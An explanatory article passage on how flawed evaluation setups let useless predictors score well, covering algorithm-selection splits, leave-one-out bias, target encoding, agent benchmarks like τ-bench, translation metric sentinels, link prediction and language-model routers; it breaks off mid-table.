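A negative share means the selector did worse than the single best algorithm. Adding more copies of the BBOB functions hardly helped, but adding different functions helped a great deal. The standard features can therefore support useful selections on functions outside the training set, at least when those functions resemble the ones in it.

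But the number of functions is only part of the explanation. Training on 24 random mixtures gave a slightly positive result, while training on the 24 BBOB functions gave a very poor one. Most of that difference is probably because the random training functions came from the same source as the test functions, while the BBOB functions lie at the edges of the range that the mixtures cover. Dietrich and colleagues did not test any deliberately useless features. A new mixture may closely resemble one in the training data, so features that only identify the nearest match might also have closed part of the gap.

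In *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection*, van der Blom and Vermetten (2026) tested selectors on 240 BBOB instances, grouped into ten per function, and on 250 random mixtures, which have no such groups. On BBOB, selectors usually beat the single best optimiser if they had enough evaluations. On the mixtures, selectors choosing among 22 optimisers almost always lost to it. Van der Blom and Vermetten suggest that BBOB is easier because its instances form well-separated clusters. This can't be the only cause, because the single best was also much stronger on the mixtures and left less room for improvement. With only four optimisers of complementary strengths to choose from, selectors often achieved at least small gains on the mixtures.

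Together, these studies make it hard to blame the tie on the features alone. They also give no reason to expect good results on unfamiliar functions, where selectors can do no better than the single best algorithm, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization*. In their survey, Cenikj and colleagues still call the standard features a sensible first choice, but warn that a selector will do well only on problems nearly identical to those in its training data.

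### What a match with useless features proves

Petelin and Cenikj caution against using their uninformative features as a general test of other feature sets. A new set that scores about 0.13 under the instance-wise split may still be informative, because a model can reach that error by recognising functions or by learning how valleys and local dips affect each optimiser. The experiment shows only that features of little or no value can score well.

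One sentence in their paper goes further, attributing any result between those from the mean ranks and the function's name to spurious correlations rather than to important properties of the problem. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, which also conflicts with their own caution. A score in that range could come from either source, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The same uncertainty affects studies of which features matter. Researchers often train a selector and then use an explanation method to find the features it relied on most. Under an instance-wise split, that method may pick out the features that best identify the function. Petelin and Cenikj compare this to studying the photographs of wolves and huskies and concluding that snow is the main difference between the animals.

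### Is the easier split a stepping stone?

Petelin and Cenikj reject the argument that the instance-wise split is a useful first stage because a method should succeed on familiar functions before it attempts new ones. They call this misguided, since better results on copies of known functions do not necessarily lead to better results on new functions. In their tests, the function's name ranked first under the instance-wise split, the landscape features second and the uninformative features third, but this order disappeared when whole functions were held out. Improving a selector's instance-wise scores might therefore only make it better at recognising the 24 functions. They ask anyone who uses the instance-wise split to explain why it suits their set of problems, especially when the test instances are shifted, scaled or rotated copies of the training functions. They admit to having used some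 of the practices they criticise.

Van der Blom and Vermetten deliberately kept the instance-wise split because they were not studying performance beyond the training distribution. They agree that BBOB is too easy a benchmark for distinguishing good selection methods from better ones, but still find it useful for checking whether a new idea works at all.

Testing on copies of familiar functions is a reasonable way to detect features that don't work. Features that help to choose an optimiser should also help on these copies, so a set that can't beat the mean ranks there is unlikely to beat them on new functions. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a set will work on new functions, because the function's name gets the best score.

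## Can a useless predictor score well when no group is shared?

A useless predictor can still score well when the training and test data have no group in common. A group-wise split prevents a predictor from looking up answers for a group it has already seen, but other problems can remain. The target may not measure what the user cares about, information about the test labels may have leaked into the training data, or the passing score may be low enough for a trivial predictor to reach.

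### Predicting the scale instead of the winner

In a second experiment, Petelin and Cenikj kept the 24 BBOB functions and the five optimisers but changed the target from ranks to how far the best value an optimiser found lay above the function's true minimum. The models' only feature was the range of the sampled heights (the highest minus the lowest). This time Petelin and Cenikj did not rescale the heights, and the BBOB functions differ enormously in scale.

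With whole functions held out, a random forest using only the range had a squared error about an order of magnitude lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the mean distance in the training data. But when Petelin and Cenikj turned the predicted distances into rankings, lowest first, the random forest's pairwise ranking error did not differ significantly from the baseline's, or from that of two models trained to predict ranks directly. A test on 24 functions could miss a small improvement in ranking, but the contrast with the squared error is still large.

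An invented example with two held-out functions, F and G, shows how this happens. Half of the training functions have a range of 10 and the other half a range of 10,000. Optimisers A and B both finish, on average, at a distance of 1% of the range, so the mean distance in the training data is (0.1 + 100)/2 = 50.05.

| Function | Range | A's distance | B's distance | Predicted from the mean | Predicted from the range |
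|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 50.05 | 0.1 |
| G | 10,000 | 120 | 80 | 50.05 | 100 |

The mean squared error is 2,695 for the baseline and 200 for the model that uses the range, so the range removes 93% of the error. But the range gives the same prediction for both optimisers, so it doesn't help in choosing between them, and the better choice is A on F and B on G. F also accounts for only about a millionth of the remaining error, so a model could choose the wrong optimiser on F without any visible effect on its score.

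The distance depends on how hard a function is and on the units of its heights. Multiplying all of G's heights by ten would multiply both distances by ten, and B would still win. Petelin and Cenikj compare this to two people who forecast the price of oil with the same model, one in euros and one in yen. The yen forecast has a far larger average error, although the two forecasts are equally good.

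Holding out functions can't remove this effect, because functions with a large range tend to produce large distances whether or not a model has seen them. The range is therefore not a shortcut for predicting distance under the definition used so far, since it would remain informative in deployment. Someone who needed to know the final error in the function's own units would want to use it. But a good prediction of distance is not evidence that the model can choose an optimiser.

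Petelin and Cenikj accept that nobody would use the range as their only feature, but many standard landscape features also change with the scale of the function, so a model can learn the scale from them without anyone intending it. An explanation method would then overstate how much those features matter for choosing an algorithm. They recommend scoring selectors on the ranking or on the algorithm chosen, and say that a baseline for predicting distance must at least take the scale into account. In the example, dividing every distance by the function's range turns the targets into 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.2% and 0.8%. The mean baseline now predicts 1% for all of them, and knowing the range no longer helps.

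### The average of the remaining labels

A predictor can also score well without any features. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one instance in each round and trains on the rest. Researchers use it when they have too few instances to set many aside for testing. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this procedure reveals the test labels.

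Suppose there are N labels with mean m, so that their sum is mN. Holding out an instance with label y leaves N − 1 labels with a sum of mN − y:

mean of the training labels = (mN − y) / (N − 1)

Only the held-out label y changes from one round to the next, so the training mean is lower whenever y is higher. With four positive instances (label 1) and six negative ones (label 0), the training mean is 3/9, or 0.33, when the held-out instance is positive and 4/9, or 0.44, when it is negative.

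A predictor that returns the negative of the training mean gives −0.33 to every positive instance and −0.44 to every negative one. Every positive instance gets the higher score, so the AUC is 1. The same is true for any set of labels that contains both classes, and Austin and colleagues confirmed it on labels they generated at random.

A useless predictor can still score well when groups are kept together. The four walkers in the earlier example were two healthy people and two patients. Holding out any one of them leaves one person with the same condition and two with the other. A rule that predicts whichever condition is rarer in the training data therefore gets all four people right under the group-wise split, without using their walking speed. The two rules that used walking speed scored 50% and 0%.

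The effect weakens as the number of held-out instances grows, since each label then has less influence on the training mean. Austin and colleagues simulated datasets of 250 to 300 instances with random labels and tested the negative-mean predictor on them:

| Instances held out at a time | Share of positives | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 90% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% or 90% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.76 |
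| 100 | 10% to 90% | 0.55 |

For the AUC, the effect also depends on pooling predictions from different folds, which are the parts of the data that take turns as the test set. Every instance in a fold has the same training mean, so the negative-mean predictor gives them all the same score and its AUC within that fold is 0.5. Researchers using leave-one-out have to pool, because they cannot compute an AUC from a single instance. Averaging accuracy over equal-sized folds gives the same result as pooling the predictions, so the rule about the rarer condition could succeed.

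### Why ordinary models score too low

The bias that helps the negative-mean predictor, which nobody would seriously propose, usually makes ordinary models look worse than they are. When the features say little about the label, most models predict something close to the training mean. That mean is lower when the held-out instance is positive, so positive instances tend to get lower scores than negative ones. In the example with ten instances, a model that returned the training mean would have an AUC of 0.

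Austin and colleagues tested three common models on random features and random labels, where a fair evaluation should give a score of 0.5. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, averaged only 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour model both averaged 0.48, because their predictions were farther from the mean.

Their remedy is to remove one more instance from the training data, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the example, holding out a positive instance and removing a negative one leaves three positives among eight, as does holding out a negative and removing a positive. The training mean is now 3/8 in every round, so it no longer depends on the held-out label. With this rebalancing, the negative-mean predictor scored 0.5 on random data, and the average for logistic regression did not differ significantly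 from 0.5.

On 49 public datasets, rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Published medical models gained much less. For example, the AUC of one that predicts preterm birth rose from 0.692 to 0.697. Models that already score well gain less because their predictions depend less on the training mean.

The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In a preprint of the paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple and pulls its predictions towards the mean. On random data, logistic regression with strong regularisation had an AUC of 0, compared with 0.48 for the weakest setting. On real data about complications of cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out led to much weaker regularisation than the rebalanced version did. A researcher who tunes a model with ordinary leave-one-out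 may therefore end up with one more prone to overfitting.

Other ways to remove the bias also have limits. If every fold has exactly the same mix of labels, the training mean never changes. With folds of five instances, this is possible when 20% of the instances are positive but not when 10% are, because each fold would need half a positive instance. For numerical targets, there may be no instance whose removal restores the mean exactly, so rebalancing only reduces the bias. Austin and colleagues found that a simpler correction, subtracting the training mean from each prediction, can inflate the score. For example, it turns a model that always predicts 0 into the negative-mean predictor.

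In *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, a statistician replies that the problem has long been known and that the traditional remedy is to leave out two instances at a time. The statistician adds that the bias is smaller for measures that change smoothly with the predicted probability, such as the log score, than for accuracy or AUC, and that much of it is likely to cancel out when two models are compared on the same data. That seems right for two similar models, but the regularisation results show that the bias need not cancel when one model's predictions stay much closer to the mean than the other's.

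### Encoding a category by its average label

The training mean can also enter a model as a feature. Many learning algorithms work best with numbers, so a category such as a hospital or a postcode has to become one. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its instances. To prevent extreme values in small categories, practitioners usually mix in a prior guess p, often the average label of the whole dataset, with a weight a:

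encoded value = (sum of labels in the category + a × p) / (instances in the category + a)

*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly this encoding can fail. Suppose the category is a record number unique to each instance, and the labels are coin flips. With a = 1 and p = 0.5, each positive training instance gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and each negative one gets 0.25. A threshold at 0.5 then classifies the training data perfectly. A test instance has a record number that was not in the training data, so it gets the prior, 0.5. The model therefore gives every test instance the same answer and is right half the time.

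In that case the problem shows up in the test score, because the encoding used only training labels. If a researcher encodes the whole dataset before splitting it, the test instances also get 0.75 or 0.25 according to their own labels. The held-out accuracy is then 100%, even though the record numbers have no predictive value.

Splitting the data by group after the encoding doesn't prevent the labels from leaking. If a dataset has two patients from each hospital and the diagnoses are again coin flips, encoding the hospitals with all the labels and no prior gives a value of 1 when both patients are ill, 0 when neither is, and 0.5 when one is. A model tested on held-out hospitals will have learned from the others that a high value means illness. On average, both patients have the same label in half of the held-out hospitals, and the model diagnoses all of these patients correctly. In the remaining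 hospitals, it diagnoses half of the patients correctly. Its expected accuracy is therefore 75%, even though the diagnoses are random. With 100 patients per hospital, each label has less influence on the encoded value, and the expected accuracy falls to about 54%.

Leaving out an instance's own label when encoding it does not solve the problem, as Prokhorenkova and colleagues show with a counterexample that uses the same arithmetic as leave-one-out cross-validation. If all instances belong to one category, leaving out a positive label gives a lower average than leaving out a negative one. With ten instances, four of them positive, and no prior, positive instances are encoded as 3/9 and negative instances as 4/9. A threshold between these values separates the training labels perfectly, even though the original category is the same for every instance and so contains no information about the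 label.

Their own method puts the training instances in random order and encodes each one using only the labels of the instances before it. For test instances, it uses all the training labels. *TabPrep* (2026), a method for constructing features from tabular data, divides the training data into folds and encodes each fold with labels from the others. A slight bias can remain, because a fold with many positives leaves fewer in the folds used to encode it. But both methods use only training labels, so any harm they do should show up in the score on a properly held-out test set.

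Target encoding is useful when done this way. *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of encoding categories across five learning algorithms and found that versions of target encoding that shrink or otherwise restrain the averages did best. When the category is the instance's group, an encoding based on training labels is the lookup table from the earlier section, which assigns the prior to a new group.

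### Credit for doing nothing

Some benchmarks have no training data to separate from the test data, but their scoring rules can still give a useless system a high score. τ-bench tests AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop, and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark scores a task by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct one. In some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for required text.

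Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent would look up the booking, find the restriction and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent, which passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had solved 35% of the airline tasks.

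The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful despite this comparison. Out of 100 tasks, for example, it might have completed 31 of the 62 that required action and correctly refused in only 4 of the other 38. A single success rate can't distinguish this agent from one that refuses well but rarely completes a request. Like the lie detector that always answers "true", the do-nothing agent shows what score is possible without skill, so a score near 38% is weak evidence of skill unless the results are broken down by type of task.

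Repeating the test makes the problem worse. To measure reliability, τ-bench also reports how many tasks an agent solves in all k attempts. A real agent's score usually falls as k rises, because it sometimes makes mistakes on tasks it can do. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues found that a second useless agent, which sent the customer the entire contents of the database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks because its output happened to include some of the required text. They found a related flaw in WebArena, a benchmark for using websites, where some questions have no valid answer and the language model that grades replies accepted an empty reply to them. They advise developers to publish the scores of trivial agents along with those of real ones.

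Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised it. The new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, has stricter evaluation criteria and includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Outside users suggested many of these corrections. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared the files from June 2025 with those from March 2026 and found substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

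These changes do not seem to have removed the credit for doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official scoring of 146 airline and banking tasks. Banking was new in 𝜏³-Bench, so the airline tasks were probably the revised ones too. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution makes no change to the database. In 23 of those, the scoring checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. That is at least 46% of the 50 airline tasks. This figure is higher than in the original test, but the tasks and the scoring have both changed since then, so it doesn't prove that the revision made matters worse.

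A benchmark can also inflate a score by excluding empty responses. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, report that the original treats empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults. It retries them up to three times and, if they persist, leaves the attempt out of the average. An agent that solved 50 easy tasks and returned only empty responses on 50 hard ones would therefore score 100%.

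Something close to this happened to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. It ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with empty responses, yet it scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. When Yano and colleagues counted persistent empty and malformed responses as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. The two scores appear to come from separate runs, but the strongest models' scores changed by only a few points.

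Counting empty responses as failures would catch an agent that never replies, but not one that replies politely to every customer and takes no action, if the only check is that the database has not changed. To recognise a justified refusal, the scoring would have to check for something that a good agent does and an idle one does not, such as looking up the booking or explaining the rule. Tasks that always require a finished product are less vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues also ran a do-nothing agent on 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, where the tests inspect the files an agent leaves behind, and it failed every one.

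## How do ranking scores reward a predictor that cannot rank within a group?

In Petelin and Cenikj's second experiment, the range of a function's heights helped to predict how far all five optimisers would finish from the minimum, but not which one would finish closest. A ranking score can still reward a predictor that uses such a feature if the score compares instances from different groups. The predictor can then do well by ranking the groups, even if it can't rank the instances within any of them.

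The best-documented case comes from machine translation. Developers compare translation systems using *metrics*, which are programs that score translations. A metric is a predictor of the score a human rater would give. The translations of one source sentence form a group.

### Two sentences and six translations

Suppose that three systems translate an easy sentence and a hard one, and human raters score the results out of 100.

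| Sentence | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Hard | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The first metric uses only the source sentence. It gives 90 to every translation of the easy sentence and 50 to every translation of the hard one. The six translations form 15 pairs. Nine pairs contain translations of different sentences, and the metric orders all nine correctly. The other six contain translations of the same sentence, and the metric ties them all. With half credit for ties, its pooled score is (9 + 3)/15 = 0.80. On the six same-sentence pairs alone, it scores 3/6 = 0.50, no better than guessing.

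A second metric ranks the translations of each sentence perfectly but ignores how hard the sentence is, so it gives each sentence's three translations scores of 3, 2 and 1. It gets all six pairs within sentences right. Of the nine pairs between sentences, it gets three right, three wrong and three tied. With ties counting half, its pooled score is (6 + 4.5)/15 = 0.70. This is lower than the first metric's score, even though the first metric can't help anyone choose between translations of the same sentence.

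This problem is worse in real test sets. With M sentences and N translations of each, the share of pairs that compare translations of the same sentence is (N − 1)/(MN − 1). That share is 40% in the example, but about 0.09% when 15 systems each translate 1,000 sentences. A metric could get all of those pairs wrong with hardly any effect on its pooled score.

### Three ways of grouping

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, define three ways to compare a metric's scores with human scores for individual translations:

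- *No grouping* compares all the translations at once.
- *Group-by-item* compares the translations of each source sentence separately, then averages the results over sentences.
- *Group-by-system* compares the translations from each system separately, then averages the results over systems.

In the example, grouping by system gives the first metric an even higher score than pooling does. Each system translated each sentence once, so every comparison within a system is between the easy sentence and the hard one.

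| Metric | No grouping | By item | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the source | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ranks only within sentences | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for metrics and has changed its grouping several times. It grouped by item for years, then switched to no grouping in 2021 because the organisers thought the alternatives gave only a partial view. In 2022 it used all three. In 2023 it used no grouping for one of its main measures, the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

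### Metrics that never see the translation

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested these choices with three "sentinels", metrics deliberately given too little information to evaluate a translation properly. One receives only the source sentence, another only the translation, and the third only the reference, a human translation that many metrics use for comparison. The source and reference sentinels have no access to the translation they are scoring. The translation sentinel can assess fluency, but not whether the translation means the same as the source.

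Perrella and colleagues built each sentinel by training XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to minimise the squared difference between its scores and human ones. They trained the sentinels on data from WMT competitions between 2017 and 2022, then entered them in the 2023 competition. The source sentinel therefore had to learn which kinds of sentence tend to get poor translations, rather than memorise individual sentences.

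The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for Chinese to English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics that do not differ significantly can share a rank, so there are 24 ranks without grouping but only 14 when grouping by item.

| Metric | No grouping | By item | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) | 0.610 (1) |
| Translation sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) | 0.578 (2) |
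| Source sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) | 0.561 (3) |
| Reference sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14) | 0.525 (4) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) | 0.378 (9) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) | 0.345 (12) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) | 0.020 (22) |

Without grouping, the source sentinel scored higher than COMET, a widely used trained metric, and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors. The sentinel's correlation with human scores was 0.54. Like the lookup table of group means, it can explain only the variance between groups, so differences between sentences must account for at least 0.54², or 29%, of the variance in human scores.

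The source and reference sentinels had to drop to zero when grouped by item, because they give every translation of a sentence the same score. The changes among the other metrics are more informative. GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on human scores, rose from seventh to joint first, and chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference, rose from 21st to eighth.

The source sentinel did best on Chinese to English. Without grouping, it ranked seventh for English to German and tenth for Hebrew to English. The official ranking for individual translations also averaged the pooled correlations with an accuracy measured within sentences, which would have put the source sentinel 32nd out of 35. The translation sentinel would still have come tenth, just ahead of COMET.

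### Do real metrics take the same shortcut?

Perrella and colleagues suspect that the leading trained metrics also rely on the difficulty of the source. Without grouping, XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650).

Some correlation with the sentinel is legitimate, because hard sentences get worse translations. A metric that reproduced the human scores exactly would have a correlation of 0.540 with the sentinel. XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation is well above that, but human scores contain noise, which lowers their correlation with anything. If noise made up about 48% of their variance, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would also reach 0.54/√0.52 = 0.75. Perrella and colleagues add that the sentinels and the leading metrics have similar designs and largely the same training data, which probably raises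 the correlation too.

They also found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, though human raters had judged many of these perfect or nearly so. This could be a bias against long translations. It could also come from training the metric to minimise squared error, which should discourage extreme scores when quality is uncertain, and longer texts offer more chances for errors. Either way, XCOMET-Ensemble doesn't depend only on difficulty, because it still ranked second when translations were grouped by item.

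### Scoring within sentences has its own loopholes

A correlation is undefined if a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Deutsch and colleagues point out that WMT left such sentences out of the average, so a metric could improve its result by giving tied scores on the hardest sentences. They confirmed this by grouping the scores of one metric, Metric-X, into a few equal-width bands. More sentences were then left out, and the average correlation over the rest was much higher.

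They proposed an accuracy measure that never drops a sentence:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs

Many metrics score to several decimal places and almost never produce exact ties. To avoid penalising them for this, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and they choose the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy on the test data.

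Under this measure, a predicted tie earns full credit if the human scores are also tied, and nothing otherwise. The source sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that are tied in the human scores. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the 2024 competition. For English to Spanish, where most translations had few or no errors, the sentinel scored 0.680 and the best of the 26 metrics scored 0.689. Without the sentinel for comparison, 0.680 might look like a respectable accuracy. For English to German, the sentinel scored 0.429 and the best metric 0.542.

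Random noise can also raise this accuracy. GEMBA-MQM's scores take only a few values, so it often produces ties, and the threshold can add ties but not remove them. Perrella and colleagues added random numbers to its scores, too small to reorder any two that differed. When human ties were rare, the noisy version did significantly better than the original. With no human ties, it would have ranked second and the original second to last, probably because every tie is then an error, while breaking ties at random gets about half of them right.

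### Correlating the differences

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson, a measure that ignores differences between sentences but accounts for how much better one translation is than another. For each pair of translations of the same sentence, it takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores. It then calculates one Pearson correlation between these two differences across the pairs from all sentences.

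In the example, the human differences are 5, 5 and 10 for the easy sentence and 10, 10 and 20 for the hard one. The metric that uses only the source has differences of zero, so it scores 0 on the measure. The metric that ranks within sentences has differences of 1, 1 and 2 for both sentences. Each pair counts in both directions, so the averages are zero and the correlation is 90/√(12 × 750) = 0.95. Computing a separate correlation for each sentence would give this metric a perfect 1, which would hide its failure to reflect the larger human differences for the hard sentence.

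Correlations computed separately for each sentence are also fragile because each one depends on only a few translations. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that error determines the correlation. The same error has little effect on the pooled measure, which includes many other differences.

DiIanni and Deutsch compared the measures on the 2024 data for English to German. Ranks out of 26 are in brackets.

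| Metric | Pearson, no grouping | Pearson, by item | Accuracy, by item | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| Translation sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| Reference sentinel | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

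All three measures that compare only translations of the same sentence rank the source and reference sentinels last. The translation sentinel ranks sixth by accuracy but 16th by pairwise differences. To find out why, DiIanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of translation error and scored it under both measures. Accuracy depended more on how often an error type occurred, and the pairwise measure more on how heavily raters penalised it. A metric given only the translation may detect many minor fluency errors but miss a smaller number of serious errors in meaning.

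Ranking the translation sentinel low does not alone prove that the new pairwise measure is better, because fluency is part of translation quality and nobody knows the sentinel's correct rank. A comparison with human raters gives more independent support. When DiIanni and Deutsch treated two further rounds of human scores for English to German as metrics, the pairwise measure ranked them first and second, while accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. The pairwise measure's main weakness is that a single extreme score can distort it.

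WMT still uses the accuracy measure, grouped by item, and now includes sentinels among its baselines. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the translation sentinel scored 0.494 on individual translations in the language pairs with references. This was higher than all 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers had prompted to act as judges. The best of these, GPT-4.1, scored 0.489, even though it could read the source. Tied scores may have put the language models at a disadvantage, as they did GEMBA-MQM. The paper's statement that the sentinels "rank lowly throughout" is therefore true of the source sentinel but not of the translation sentinel.

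The choice of translation systems also affects which metrics look good. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, divide human penalties into those for adequacy, or getting the meaning right, and those for fluency. They describe a set of systems by

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where both variances are across systems. If they are 4 and 1, β is 0.8, and a metric that detects errors of meaning will tend to look better than one that detects clumsy phrasing. With the variances reversed, the advantage would tend to go the other way. WMT's systems are a small, filtered sample that changes every year, so Shayegh and Kazemi suggest choosing β deliberately and weighting the systems to match.

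### Popular nodes in networks

A related problem affects link prediction, the task of finding missing connections in a network, such as friendships between people. Researchers usually hide some links and test whether a method can distinguish them from randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, show that this test rewards methods for using each node's degree (its number of links).

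The reason is that connected and unconnected pairs are sampled differently. A node with 90 links is nine times as likely as a node with 10 to appear in a randomly chosen link. When researchers choose the nodes for unconnected pairs uniformly at random, the two nodes are equally likely to appear.

Suppose a network has 1,000 popular nodes with 90 links each and 9,000 ordinary nodes with 10 links each, and is otherwise random. The popular nodes make up a tenth of all nodes but have half of all link ends.

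| Popular nodes in the pair | Hidden links | Random unconnected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |

A method that only counts the popular nodes in each pair scores the hidden link above the unconnected pair 65% of the time and equal to it 30% of the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.80, although it uses no information about which popular node belongs with which ordinary one.

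Aiyappa and colleagues found that a method based only on degree can perform almost as well as possible on the usual test. They correct the test by choosing nodes for unconnected pairs in proportion to their degree, so that popular nodes are as common in unconnected pairs as in connected ones. In the invented network, this would lower the counting method's AUC to about 0.5.

The parallel with translation is only partial. When possible friends are ranked for one person, that person's own popularity is the same for every candidate, so it can't help rank them, just as the difficulty of a source sentence can't help rank its translations. But the candidates' popularity can help. In the invented network, half of a person's hidden friends are popular but only a tenth of random candidates are, so ranking candidates by popularity would give an AUC of 0.70. The correction removes this useful information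 along with the useless information.

In the published version of the paper, Aiyappa and colleagues defend the correction with two results. The corrected benchmark agreed better with how well methods performed at recommendation, and models trained on the corrected pairs relied less on degree and learned more of the network's structure.

### When differences between groups are part of the task

Some users need to compare translations of different sentences. A publisher with one machine translation of each sentence might want to send the worst ones to a human translator. A metric that ranked translations of the same sentence perfectly but used a different scale for each sentence would not help, because the publisher has only one translation of each. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by item doesn't test whether a metric can judge quality in absolute terms, and say that evaluations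 should find a fairer way to include this ability.

Predicting difficulty from the source alone is also useful for choosing test sentences, where difficulty is the target rather than a shortcut. To make the 2025 test harder, WMT's organisers selected sentences using a difficulty estimator whose only input is the source. The estimator comes from the same research as the updated source sentinel they used as a baseline.

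Freitag and colleagues dropped the Pearson correlation in 2024 because people more often use metrics to compare systems, or to choose among several translations of one sentence, than to estimate absolute quality. Algorithm selectors and language-model routers also choose among candidates for a single instance. A predictor that scores well only between groups does no better than chance at these choices. The pairwise ranking error in Petelin and Cenikj's first experiment avoids this problem because it compares optimisers on the same function.

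Even when the comparison between sentences matters, a metric should do better than the source sentinel, which can identify hard sentences before anyone has translated them. For Chinese-to-English translation in 2023, only four real metrics had a significantly higher pooled correlation than the sentinel. COMET's correlation was lower than the sentinel's, so by that measure a publisher would have done better to use the sentinel.

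The sentinel's advantage may not last, because it depends on new systems doing badly on the same kinds of sentence as the old ones. Its pooled correlation for English to German fell from 0.469 in 2023 to 0.262 in 2024. The systems, the test sentences and the raters' scores all changed between those years, so we can't attribute the drop to better translation alone.

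## Do routers among language models learn more than the type of query?

Language-model routing is algorithm selection with language models as the candidates. For each query, a *router* picks the model most likely to answer well. Models have different strengths, so a good router could do better than any single model. It could also save money by sending easy queries to cheap models.

To build a router, researchers run every candidate model on benchmark questions and record which answers are correct. The router learns from this record and the text of the questions, then chooses a model for each new query before any model has answered it. One of the simplest methods, nearest-neighbour lookup, converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For a new query, it finds the training queries with the most similar embeddings and picks the model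 that did best on them.

Researchers commonly train and test routers on random splits of the same datasets. *IRT-Router* (2025), for example, uses 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for its main test. If each dataset is a group, this is an instance-wise split. A router can score well by recognising that a query comes from a set of medical exam questions and choosing the model that did best on the training questions from that set. The optimisation model given only a function's name succeeded in the same way.

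### What the name of the dataset is worth

Suppose that half of the queries are about maths and half about programming. Model A gets 80% of the maths queries right and 40% of the programming queries, while model B gets 50% and 70%. Each model alone scores 60%. A router that uses only the type of query can send maths to A and programming to B, and scores 75%. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove that a router using only such a label can't do better than this. Its maximum score is the accuracy of the best model for each label, weighted by how common the label is. If the two models' errors are independent within each type, at least one of them is right on 86% of the queries, so always choosing a model that is right when there is one would add 11 points.

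Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities on real models in *LLMRouterBench*. They tested 20 small models on 15 datasets covering maths, programming, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition, and separately tested 13 larger models, including GPT-5, on ten datasets. Both tests used a 70/30 split, repeated with five random seeds. Their reference points include a *dataset oracle*, which picks the best model for each dataset in hindsight. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

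| Method of selection | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
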